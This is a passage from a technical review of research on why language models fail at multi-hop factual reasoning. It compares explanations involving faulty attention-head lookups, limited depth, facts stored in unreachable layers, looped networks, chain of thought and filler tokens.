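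As a control, Liu and colleagues ran the same optimisation starting from random sets of rows of the same size. Average accuracy with those sets was at most 13.5%, compared with 90% or more for the rows they had found. Switching off the original rows helped much less when they reworded the problems, with average gains of 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores on the original wording also include problems they had used to find the rows.

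These results support the idea that recurring errors can come from a small part of a model. They fit poorly with the narrower claim that one or a few attention heads cause the errors, because even 0.25% of the MLP rows in a model of this size is thousands of rows.

### Does a successful repair identify the cause?

Among 784 heads, some will look helpful on ten wrong answers by luck, so picking the best head afterwards overestimates how well it works. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing their heads on 100 fresh errors, and by training and evaluating the selector on different examples. On new errors from the five training tasks, the selector picked a head whose removal corrected the error 75% to 87% of the time. On the two tasks not used in training, the figure ranged from 36% for Llama 3 to 82% for Qwen3.

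The researchers left out a small number of errors that none of the shortlisted heads could correct, at least when preparing the training data, so these rates may be slightly too high. The accuracy on complete problems is a better guide because it includes every failure. Of those figures, only the ones for the learned selector measure what the method can do by itself, because the oracle requires already knowing the answer.

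A harder problem is that editing a head can change a model's behaviour even if the head didn't cause that behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pointed out that a successful edit to one component doesn't show that the edit had to be there, or that it was the best place for it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this on truthfulness by choosing 24 single heads at random and searching for the best possible edit to each. Five of these edits worked as well as the edits at the supposedly correct location.

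Forcing a chosen answer is harder with a knockout than with those edits, because setting a head's output to zero leaves the researcher nothing to tune. The random-head comparison also shows that the choice of head matters. But several details of the work by Li and colleagues suggest that there were still ways to influence the result.

In the coin task, removing any one of four heads had roughly the same benefit. The four may work in sequence, so that removing any one disrupts the whole process, but the knockouts alone don't establish that. Five of the eight shortlisted heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in the first layer, where attention has only the raw token vectors as input. Removing one of these at every position changes how the model reads the entire prompt, and even a slight change may be enough to alter its answer when two names are nearly tied.

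The same head can also help on one task and cause errors on another. Head 11 in layer 3 was one of the basic heads in the coin task, but in multiplication, removing it corrected errors in which the model took the wrong digit. "Erroneous" therefore describes what a head does on a particular prompt rather than a general defect in the head.

The direct test would be to replace the suspect head's output with its output from a matching correct run, then put the faulty output into the correct run. If the first swap corrected the answer and the second caused the same error, there would be much stronger evidence that the head is the cause. Sandoval swapped the layer 10 attention pattern in both directions and got both results, but only for one comparison of numbers.

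Finding a head that behaves differently in wrong answers is weaker evidence than a knockout. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) reports that the outputs of some heads drift in a recognisable direction when reasoning goes wrong. *COMPASS* (2026) found that many heads carry information about whether an answer is correct, but only a few of them change the answer when intervened on.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states to detect wrong reasoning. Given one correct and one wrong chain of reasoning, their detector would identify the wrong one about 95% of the time. They could not use the same signal to correct the errors.

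Finally, the repair leaves most errors uncorrected. Even with the oracle marking every mistake, Qwen2.5-7B still missed 38.7% of the problems, and Llama 3 still scored 0% at multiplication. Supporters of the localised-lookup account can reply that a shortlist of ten heads and a vote among three is a crude method, and that a better choice of heads might correct more. That is possible, but so far removing single heads recovers most of the lost answers on the coin task in some models, and only 14% to 34% of them across all seven tasks.

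### Why longer problems bring more lookup errors

Anyone who attributes most mistakes to one kind of lookup also has to explain why longer problems produce more of them. Li and colleagues propose that extra hops intensify the competition between heads. A longer problem has more names and intermediate results to search through. Once a problem is longer than those in the model's training data, the heads that find the right name may become less reliable, and heads that follow local patterns, such as repeating a recent name, may determine the output more often.

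A simpler explanation, which requires no change in the competition, is that a problem with 50 events needs five times as many lookups as one with 10. If the error rate is constant and the model never recovers from an error, Qwen2.5-7B's score of 48.3% on 50 events corresponds to an error rate of about 1.4% per event. Compounded over 10 events, the same rate would give a score of about 86%. With the oracle's help, the model's score of 81.2% corresponds to an error rate of about 0.4% per event.

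On this reading, the localised-lookup and error-accumulation accounts are both right about the coin task, because one unreliable kind of lookup causes most of the errors and having to repeat it makes them more frequent.

The two explanations could also work together. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 40.5% with two documents to an average of 23.3% with 18, so a single lookup can become harder when there is more irrelevant text around it. A list of 50 coin events likewise contains more names to confuse than a list of 10. To show that the extra names cause more confusion, researchers would need to find that the error rate per lookup rises with the length of the problem. Li and colleagues report growth in errors per problem, which would occur even if each lookup stayed equally reliable.

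## When the first answer arrives too late in the network

A model can identify the bridge entity correctly and still answer wrongly because it does so too late in the network. This kind of failure can be traced to one intermediate result, but it also depends on depth. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, and much of the later work either tests it or reinterprets their results.

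### When the bridge entity becomes readable

Biran's team built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. They filtered out questions the model could answer by associating the song directly with the answer. They also dropped a question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song ("The spouse of the performer is"), because it might simply have named someone famous. At least 70,000 questions remained for each model, and from these they sampled 172 to 656 that the model answered correctly and 202 to 595 that it missed despite knowing both facts.

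They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the state at "Imagine" revealed the bridge entity, and the first at which the state at "is" revealed the answer. The table shows the average layer for each model.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, correct questions | Bridge entity, missed questions | Answer, correct questions | Answer, missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
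| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in the network, on average, for missed questions than for correctly answered ones, and the delay was mostly small. These averages leave out every question in which Patchscopes never found the entity. It found the entity in 41% to 78% of missed questions, depending on the model.

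Even the largest delay, three layers in Llama 3 8B, left about 20 layers for the second hop. When that model answered correctly, the answer became readable fewer than five layers after the bridge entity, so by this count the model had plenty of layers left on the questions it missed.

The bridge entity might instead arrive too late for the transfer from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues looked for the start of this transfer by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and by checking when John Lennon became readable at "is". In five of the six models, the transfer seemed to start earlier in missed questions. In Llama 3 8B, it started at about layer 7 on average, before the bridge entity became readable at layer 12.

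This comparison is flawed, however, because it used different tests for the two groups. Blocking attention counted as evidence of a transfer on correctly answered questions only if it made the answer wrong, while any change in the generated text counted on missed questions. The looser test could give an earlier layer for missed questions even if the transfer happened at the same layer in both groups.

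### Back-patching: giving a late result more layers

If the result comes too late, sending it back to an earlier layer should help. In a 32-layer model, one back-patch might work like this:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at "Imagine" after layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the vector at "Imagine" after layer 5 with the saved one.
3. Let layers 6 to 32 run normally and read the answer.

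The saved vector has already been through 20 layers and goes through another 27, so the computation can use 47 layers in a 32-layer model. Unlike the memory injections of Sakarvadia and colleagues, the method adds no outside information and doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge entity.

Biran and colleagues tried different pairs of source and target layers, first at "Imagine" and then at "is". They counted a missed question as recovered if at least one pair produced the right answer.

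| Model | Recovered by patching at "Imagine" | Recovered by patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates overstate what the method could achieve, because the best pair of layers is chosen afterwards, separately for each question. A 32-layer model has about 500 possible pairs. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Real pairs are far from independent, and a random disturbance would rarely produce one particular name unless the model was already close to giving it. But the model often was close, since Patchscopes found the right answer at "is" in 33% to 65% of missed questions.

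Back-patching also kept 100% of the correct answers correct, but this too required only one successful pair of layers per question, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. Biran's team did not present it as a practical method, since nobody had a rule for choosing the layers in advance.

In Llama 2 13B, patches at "is" worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. Patches at "Imagine" never worked when the target was a high layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier patching experiment on 46 two-step questions with Vicuna 13B, where inserting a state at layers 6 to 16 worked best. They suggested that later insertions failed because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. Some of this pattern might appear even if that explanation is wrong, because a change in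 an early layer affects more of the computation.

Even a genuine recovery has two possible explanations. Back-patching runs the saved state through more layers, but it also gives the state access to the lower layers, which may contain facts that the upper layers lack. Biran and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Facts stored where the second hop can't use them

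Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) explained in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* how a network could come to lack facts in its upper layers. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities and on two-hop questions that combined 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only as individual facts.

The network first memorised the training questions. After about 50 times as many training steps, it could also answer nearly all new questions that combined facts from the 95%. But it answered no questions that combined facts from the 5%, even after 2 million steps.

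Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the network has to store. Memorising everything would mean storing about 314,000 items: the 40,000 facts and some 274,000 two-hop answers. If the network learns to combine facts, it needs one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second, or at most 80,000 items. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores fewer items.

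However, training rewards the network for storing a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact serves as a second hop. A fact that appears only on its own stays in the lower layers, where the second hop can't reach it. On this account, the network has enough layers, but it fails because of where the fact is stored.

Zhang and colleagues used almost the same design in August 2026. They divided the test questions into four groups according to how each fact had appeared in training. Their eight-layer network could answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had already served as a second hop. The last column gives the results for a version of the network that uses its layers twice.

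| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two-hop questions | In two-hop questions | 100% | 100% |
| Only on its own | In two-hop questions | Over 80% | 97% |
| In two-hop questions | Only on its own | Near 0% | 97% |
| Only on its own | Only on its own | Near 0% | 84% |

All four groups require two hops, so a simple shortage of layers can't explain why the standard network did well on two groups and failed on the other two. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had also found that training must include the second-hop fact used as a second hop.

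### Upper layers that output an entity but can't reason from it

According to Zhang and colleagues, learning that Japan's capital is Tokyo teaches layers 6 to 8 only to output "Tokyo" once the lower layers have found it, not to get from Japan to Tokyo themselves. Two experiments support this explanation. The first tested whether a single linear transformation could turn the layer 5 state into the final state. It worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass on an answer that is already there, but much less well for two-hop questions.

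In the second experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the entity's position, three layers at a time. On single facts, blocking it in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. On two-hop questions, blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The upper layers therefore perform a lookup in two-hop questions that they don't perform for single facts.

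In the first repair, the researchers trained the upper layers on single facts presented as internal states. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the network would keep its other abilities. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original network.

In a related experiment, researchers trained the upper half of the network on every fact using ordinary word vectors instead of internal states. Accuracy rose from near zero to almost 100% on questions where only the second fact had been missing from two-hop training. This directly supports the misplaced-knowledge explanation, since the network needed only to learn the same facts in different layers.

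But accuracy reached only about 4% when both facts had appeared only on their own, and it fell from over 80% to about 6% when this was true of just the first fact. Training the lower and upper halves separately raised accuracy to 15% in the first case and 25% in the second. So having the facts in the upper layers is not always enough, because those layers must also be able to use the state they receive from the lower ones.

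The second repair addresses both problems by using the same weights for the bottom four layers and the top four. Any fact available to the first hop is then available to the second, and the same layers must handle both words and internal states. After this training, the state for a bridge entity at layer 5 closely resembled the state that the entity's name produces at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). In the standard network, the similarity was about zero.

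The looped network answered most questions in all four groups, although the exact scores are uncertain. For questions whose two facts had each appeared only on their own, an appendix gives about 60% rather than 84%. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the looped GPT-style network scored 66% for this group.

More layers also helped. A looped network with four layers scored only about 10% on the hardest group, and versions with up to 24 layers scored higher. Those versions also had more parameters, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from depth.

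The same dependence on training appears when models learn facts about people. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes GPT-2 models that learned biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in training text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mix of training text, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about these people. It answered at most 2% correctly for people who had appeared only in text stating single facts, regardless of which of nine formats the researchers used for the combined facts.

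Accuracy also depended on the wording of the training text. It stayed at 2% when the text named the intermediate person, but rose to 54% with ordinary sentences that left the person unstated, possibly because only these sentences require the network to find the person internally, as the test question does.

### A readable entity in an unusable form

Looping doesn't always work, and one of its failures is close to a single faulty step. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small looped network on facts about two separate groups of 500 entities. The two-hop training questions covered only the first group, so no entity in the second group served as a bridge during training.

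After the first pass, the network assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct bridge entity, even for the second group. The second pass used the same layers, so it had access to every fact. Yet the network correctly answered only 8.3% of two-hop questions about the second group. The state representing the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with the vector that normally represents the entity's name in the input.

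Fu and colleagues then blended the state with the ordinary input vector for the entity to which the network gave the highest probability. They changed only one position, between the two passes, and did no further training. Accuracy rose to 25.9% when the input vector made up 10% of the blend, and approached 100% when it made up about half.

Changing one vector at one position restored nearly all the lost answers, which strongly supports the view that the fault is localised. But the localised-lookup account attributes such failures to attention heads that don't retrieve something, and here the first lookup had succeeded. The network had found the right entity but represented it in a form that the next lookup couldn't use, much as Balesni and colleagues had speculated.

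Zhang and colleagues' looped network probably did better because its training data was easier to generalise from. They withheld a random 5% of facts from the two-hop questions, so almost every entity still served as a bridge in some of those questions. They also trained the network on about seven two-hop questions per fact, compared with two for the first group in the *DiscoLoop* experiment.

Zhang and Chen made the task harder by writing the facts as short sentences. Standard networks, looped networks, and the modified loop that Fu's team designed to solve the problem each answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities that had never served as bridges. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of a network that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input vector, in a separate slot. Two of them answered almost all the questions when training scored only the final answer.

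The form of the bridge entity may also explain why Balesni and colleagues had no success when they trained Llama to store the two facts in the right order. Their attempt to bring the state closer to the entity's input vector failed on new questions, so it couldn't test this explanation.

A simpler remedy is to add training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposed this to connect the two hops. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested the idea with 20 relations that could appear at either hop and no two-hop training questions. Accuracy stayed at zero, so these examples alone are not a general solution.

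### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

All these explanations assume that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four hops. In some cases, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject, which they call layer-order inversion.

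In Llama 3, the answer to a correctly answered four-hop question first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared first on average, as is usual, at layer 4.6, and the answer at layer 10.1. When both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

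The evidence for inversion is weaker than these percentages suggest. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average at every number of hops. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers. Liu and colleagues warn that it may produce common names, such as countries, that match the answer by coincidence. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the answer in Llama 3 still appeared before the first bridge entity on average, but with one version of this filter the gap was less than 0.2 layers.

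They propose that models recall many possibilities at once and select among them later. In the early layers, "Imagine" may bring to mind John Lennon, while the whole phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" makes Yoko Ono more likely at the last token, even before the model has clearly identified Lennon. Attention in the later layers then extracts the answer from whatever the model has recalled. In this recall-and-extract account, several routes contribute to the final probability:

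P(answer | question) = sum over routes of P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One route goes hop by hop, and another goes directly from the wording of the question to the answer. If the first route has a weight of 70% and gives "Yoko Ono" a probability of 60%, and the second has a weight of 30% and gives it 20%, the combined probability is 48%. The direct route resembles the shortcuts that Biran's filters were designed to remove. Liu and colleagues selected questions by checking whether the model answered the whole question and each single hop correctly, which doesn't rule out such shortcuts.

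They also tested whether early recall at the last token affects the answer. They replaced one internal state at a time with a state from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did. In Llama 3, it had a much weaker effect than replacing states at the subject. Llama 3, which showed the clearest inversion, therefore seems to depend less on the early answer than GPT-J does.

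On questions that the models missed despite knowing every fact, later entities in the chain were harder to read in the early layers. In the later layers, the right answer often failed to stand out from the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to weak recall and weak extraction. But a model about to give a wrong answer would probably show weaker traces of the right one whatever caused the error, so these observations don't establish the cause.

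They explain back-patching in the same way, saying that putting a late state into an early layer makes the model more likely to recall the answer. This explanation fits the results, but it would also fit almost any repair that made the right answer more likely.

### Three readings of the same failures

Limited depth could also explain why back-patching helps, since it gives the model more layers. On this view, the number of layers left after the bridge entity appears is misleading, because the model may still have to transfer the entity, combine it with the second relation and retrieve a fact before the last layer. GPT-J's results on longer chains fit this explanation. Of the questions whose parts it knew, it missed 56% at two hops, 73% at three and 81% at four. Llama 3 8B, however, missed 41% at two hops and 59% at both three and four.

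Someone who blames one faulty lookup would say the failure lies in the handover from the first lookup to the second. The *DiscoLoop* repair supports this for one small looped network. The evidence from pretrained models is less clear. Back-patching recovers many answers only when the researcher can try hundreds of pairs of layers, and nobody has shown that one particular handover fails across most missed questions.

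According to the misplaced-knowledge explanation, the failure is a fault of learning. This best explains why networks of the same depth succeed or fail depending on whether a fact served as a second hop in training. It would also help explain why the large models tested by Detkov and colleagues combined facts from the prompt much more reliably than facts from memory. Attention can read the prompt at any layer, but a remembered fact is available only in the layers that store it.

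Depth still matters on this reading, because a standard transformer can't return to the layer where it stored a fact. More layers would help if training put another copy of the fact in them, but the results from small networks give no reason to expect this for facts the model has seen only in isolation. Large models learn from far more varied text, where the same fact may appear in many roles, so misplaced facts could account for a smaller share of their errors.

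## What changes when the model gets more serial steps or more training

If a model fails because it runs out of layers, extra serial steps should help, especially on questions with the longest chains. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Tughanbulut Kurtulush tested this prediction by comparing short direct answers with written chains of thought in three open models. The prediction came from a theorem by Chen and colleagues, although the theorem applies only to impossibly long prompts.

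The five benchmarks were GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science) and HumanEval (short Python functions). The models could write up to 64 tokens for a direct answer on MATH, 256 on HumanEval and 32 on the other three. The limit for a chain of thought was 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy with a direct answer and then with a chain of thought.

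| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Chain of thought added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two maths benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had also predicted that it would lower scores on MMLU, but it didn't. An early draft reported a loss there only because the scoring program took the first option letter in each response as the answer. The large loss for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval remains unexplained, but HumanEval is a poor test of serial steps because the models wrote a whole function under both conditions.

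### Longer problems within one benchmark

Maths problems and science questions differ in much more than their number of steps, so a comparison within one benchmark is more informative. Kurtulush grouped the problems by an estimate of how many steps each one needs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Estimated steps | MATH, direct | MATH, chain of thought | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought |
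|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The gain from writing out the steps grows with the number of steps a problem needs, from 43 to 67 points on MATH and from 44 to 86 on GSM8K, as the depth-limit account predicts. (The last GSM8K group has only 14 problems, so 7.1% is one correct answer.) But a gain of more than 40 points on one-step problems is surprising if the number of steps is what matters. The gain would also grow if the model had enough layers but was less reliable at silent steps than at written ones, because errors would accumulate over the additional steps in longer problems.

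Kurtulush reports a similar gradient for HumanEval, but those figures seem to predate a correction. The direct scores in the step groups average about 16%, which was the model's overall score before Kurtulush fixed an error in the scoring program. The corrected overall score is 62.2%.

The step counts are rough estimates based on the number of calculator steps in GSM8K and equations in MATH, and a problem with more equations may also be harder in other ways. The comparison between benchmarks relies on even cruder labels. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark one type of computation, then had another language model label 964 individual questions. Agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7 set in advance. The labels matched on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions.

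The models may also have seen MMLU and ARC questions in training. If so, the small gains on those benchmarks don't show that the questions need few steps. For maths, Kurtulush checked for memorisation with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The gains were still 60 to 65 points, so memorised answers don't explain them.

A model limited to 32 tokens can still use up to 32 forward passes, because it runs one for each token it generates. It could fit a short intermediate result into its "direct" answer, so the true gap between one pass and many may be larger than the tables show.

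### Written steps supply more than depth

As with self-ask, writing out a step gives the next lookup a new pass through the layers and also makes the intermediate answer available as text.

Gains from chain of thought fit the depth-limit account, but they also fit the view that models represent the bridge entity in a form that the next lookup can't use. Both accounts predict larger gains on longer chains, since each extra hop adds another intermediate result that the model would otherwise have to pass to the next lookup without writing it out. Kurtulush acknowledges that the gains are also ambiguous because a long answer gives the model more computation of every kind.

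Other methods change depth and form separately:

| Method | Longer chain of computation | Intermediate answer in its ordinary input form |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the steps out | Yes | Yes |
| Adding meaningless filler tokens | No | No |
| Running the same layers again | Yes | No |
| Feeding the final internal state back in as the next input | Yes | No |
| Blending the entity's input vector into a hidden state | No | Yes |

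The last row shows the repair by Fu and colleagues, which corrected nearly all of a looped network's wrong answers to questions about unfamiliar entities without adding layers or loops. It also raised accuracy on new questions about familiar entities from 71.1% to nearly 100%. The network therefore didn't need more depth, but it did need both of its passes. On the two-hop questions it had trained on, it scored 8.8% when the researchers read the answer after one pass and 100% after two.

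### Filler tokens: more room at the same depth

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 50, placed between the question and the answer. They let the model do more computation in parallel, but they add no layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps hardly changes.

*Think before you speak* (2023) argues that filler tokens can help when a task needs many more independent operations than the question has tokens. But they don't remove the depth limit. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) accordingly ranks filler below chain of thought in computational power.

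*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, both early commercial models, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Newer models did benefit in Greenblatt's tests, which used a meaningless count as filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks also found gains in two open models in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). The rows of this table differ in the type and length of filler.

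| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered one | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two remembered numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of a two-hop answer | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

As filler, dots, numbers and letters in order all worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help at all, which makes sense because causal masking prevents those positions from containing any information about the question.

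The equations are the most revealing task because each value depends on the one before. Filler gave the models more positions to work in but no more layers, so with those positions they already had enough layers for every question that filler helped them get right. Too few layers alone can't explain their errors on those questions without filler, although extra width can sometimes make up for missing layers.

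Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it solved the equations with filler. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but were spread across the filler positions. With a written chain of thought, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to give the model more positions for its ordinary single-pass computation, rather than turning that computation into a step-by-step derivation.

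The model's answers depended partly on its internal states at the dots. The researchers copied the states at 100 dots from one question into another that had the same number to add but a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

When DeepSeek V3 incorrectly added two remembered numbers, both numbers were still readable at the filler positions, but the sum was missing. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. Filler provides neither more depth nor a readable intermediate answer, so it can't show which would have corrected the remaining errors.

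### Extra passes without written words

A looped transformer feeds its output back into the same layers, so running four layers twice gives as many serial steps as eight ordinary layers, but with half as many weights. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) compared these two networks, using the same amount of computation for each.

The test questions combined facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The ordinary eight-layer network never learned to answer them, as Wang and colleagues had found. The looped network did, long after it had memorised its training data. Because both networks had the same depth, the benefit must have come from reusing the weights. This fits the explanation that ordinary networks store facts in layers that the second hop can't access.

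A second experiment by Kohli and colleagues gives the depth-limit account much better support. They trained four-layer looped networks on two-hop chains, adding a hop each time accuracy on new questions reached 95%. A network with six loops reached 13 hops and one with eight loops reached 16, which is about two layers per hop in both cases.

The researchers then changed only the number of loops at test time, keeping the weights, the facts and the wording of the questions the same. With the original number, the networks struggled on chains longer than those in training. With more loops, the six-loop network could answer questions of up to 17 hops and the eight-loop network up to 24, so the extra serial steps must have made the difference.

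These gains appeared only in networks trained with more than four loops, so a network has to learn how to use extra loops. Too many loops also made the answers worse. The gap between the network's scores for the right answer and its closest rival grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, even on easier questions.

Extra passes don't always help a pretrained model. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on two sets of two-hop questions in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. One method, Coconut, feeds internal states back into the model in place of written words. It scored 33.7% on the first set and 32.6% on the second, about the same as direct answers (33.5% and 31.9%). Chain of thought scored 54.8% and 43.1%.

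Amos and colleagues' own method, Thinking States, matched chain of thought on both sets. As the model reads the question, a small extra module writes short thoughts in ordinary words. Another module turns these into vectors and adds them to the next part of the question at an early layer. Coconut also gives the model more serial steps, so the readable form of the thoughts may be what helped. But the training also differed, because Thinking States was trained with the right thought at each point in the question, whereas nobody knows in advance what Coconut's internal states should be.

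Nor did readable thoughts recover everything. On GSM8K, Thinking States scored 42.2%, compared with 34.1% for direct answers and 60.5% for chain of thought.

A model with enough passes for every step may still not compute one step per pass. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer network to work through six internal "thoughts" before answering. The task was to multiply a number by the next one in a list, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. At two and three hops, every intermediate result was readable in the thoughts. From four hops on, only the last one or two were readable, even though at four and five hops there were still more thoughts than intermediate results.

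Liang and Pan attribute this to a shortcut in the arithmetic. When the network multiplies by 10, for example, the result depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5, which makes much of the earlier history irrelevant. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything other than zero loses no information. With prime divisors, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became harder to read or disappeared. The network had learned to exploit the shortcut and had no reliable method for the full chain.

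### The same depth with more training

Another way to test for a depth limit is to keep the number of layers fixed and change the training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers, on made-up facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data included every individual fact and a varying number of questions that combined two, three or four of them. The table shows how many training questions the model needed to answer at least 80% of new ones correctly.

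| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The experiments covered only a few training sizes, so the true thresholds could be somewhat lower. But accuracy on new questions jumped from 6.3% to 100% when the training set grew from one million to two million four-hop questions about the larger group. Anyone who had stopped at a million might have concluded that 12 layers are too few for four hops.

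The network needed two million four-hop questions mainly because 20 relations can form 160,000 different sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, it learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. With all the combinations allowed, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions if it learned two-hop and then three-hop questions first. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

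If a network learns a task after more training at the same depth, its earlier failure can't have been an architectural limit, because that number of layers was enough for a solution that training had not yet found. A network that never improves might lack either enough layers or the right training, so continued failure doesn't show which is the cause. Success at four hops also doesn't show that the same network could manage 40.

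The trained network did use depth for each hop. By swapping internal states between questions, Yao and colleagues found that the first hop mattered mainly in the first layer, the second in the next two, and later hops higher up. They also proved that some sets of relations require a number of layers that grows with the number of hops *k*:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* is the length of the vectors and *H* is the number of heads. The proof assumes that where each head attends doesn't depend on the person the question starts with. Even with that assumption, the formula is far too weak to explain failures at three or four hops, because for this network, with 16-bit values, it requires more than 12 layers only for questions with more than about 14 million hops.

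The amount of training data needed could become impractical long before the model has too few layers. If each additional hop kept multiplying the data by ten, as it did for the larger group, six hops would require 200 million questions.

### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Ordinary text may contain few examples that teach a model to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. For *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the rest used variants of linear attention or similar recurrent designs.

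The two-hop test took about 100 tokens. Three sentences gave three people's birth years, and three more each stated that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, so guessing among the three stated years would score 33.3%.

Every type of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of guessing, while those transformers reached about 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked it out only about a quarter of the time. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt.

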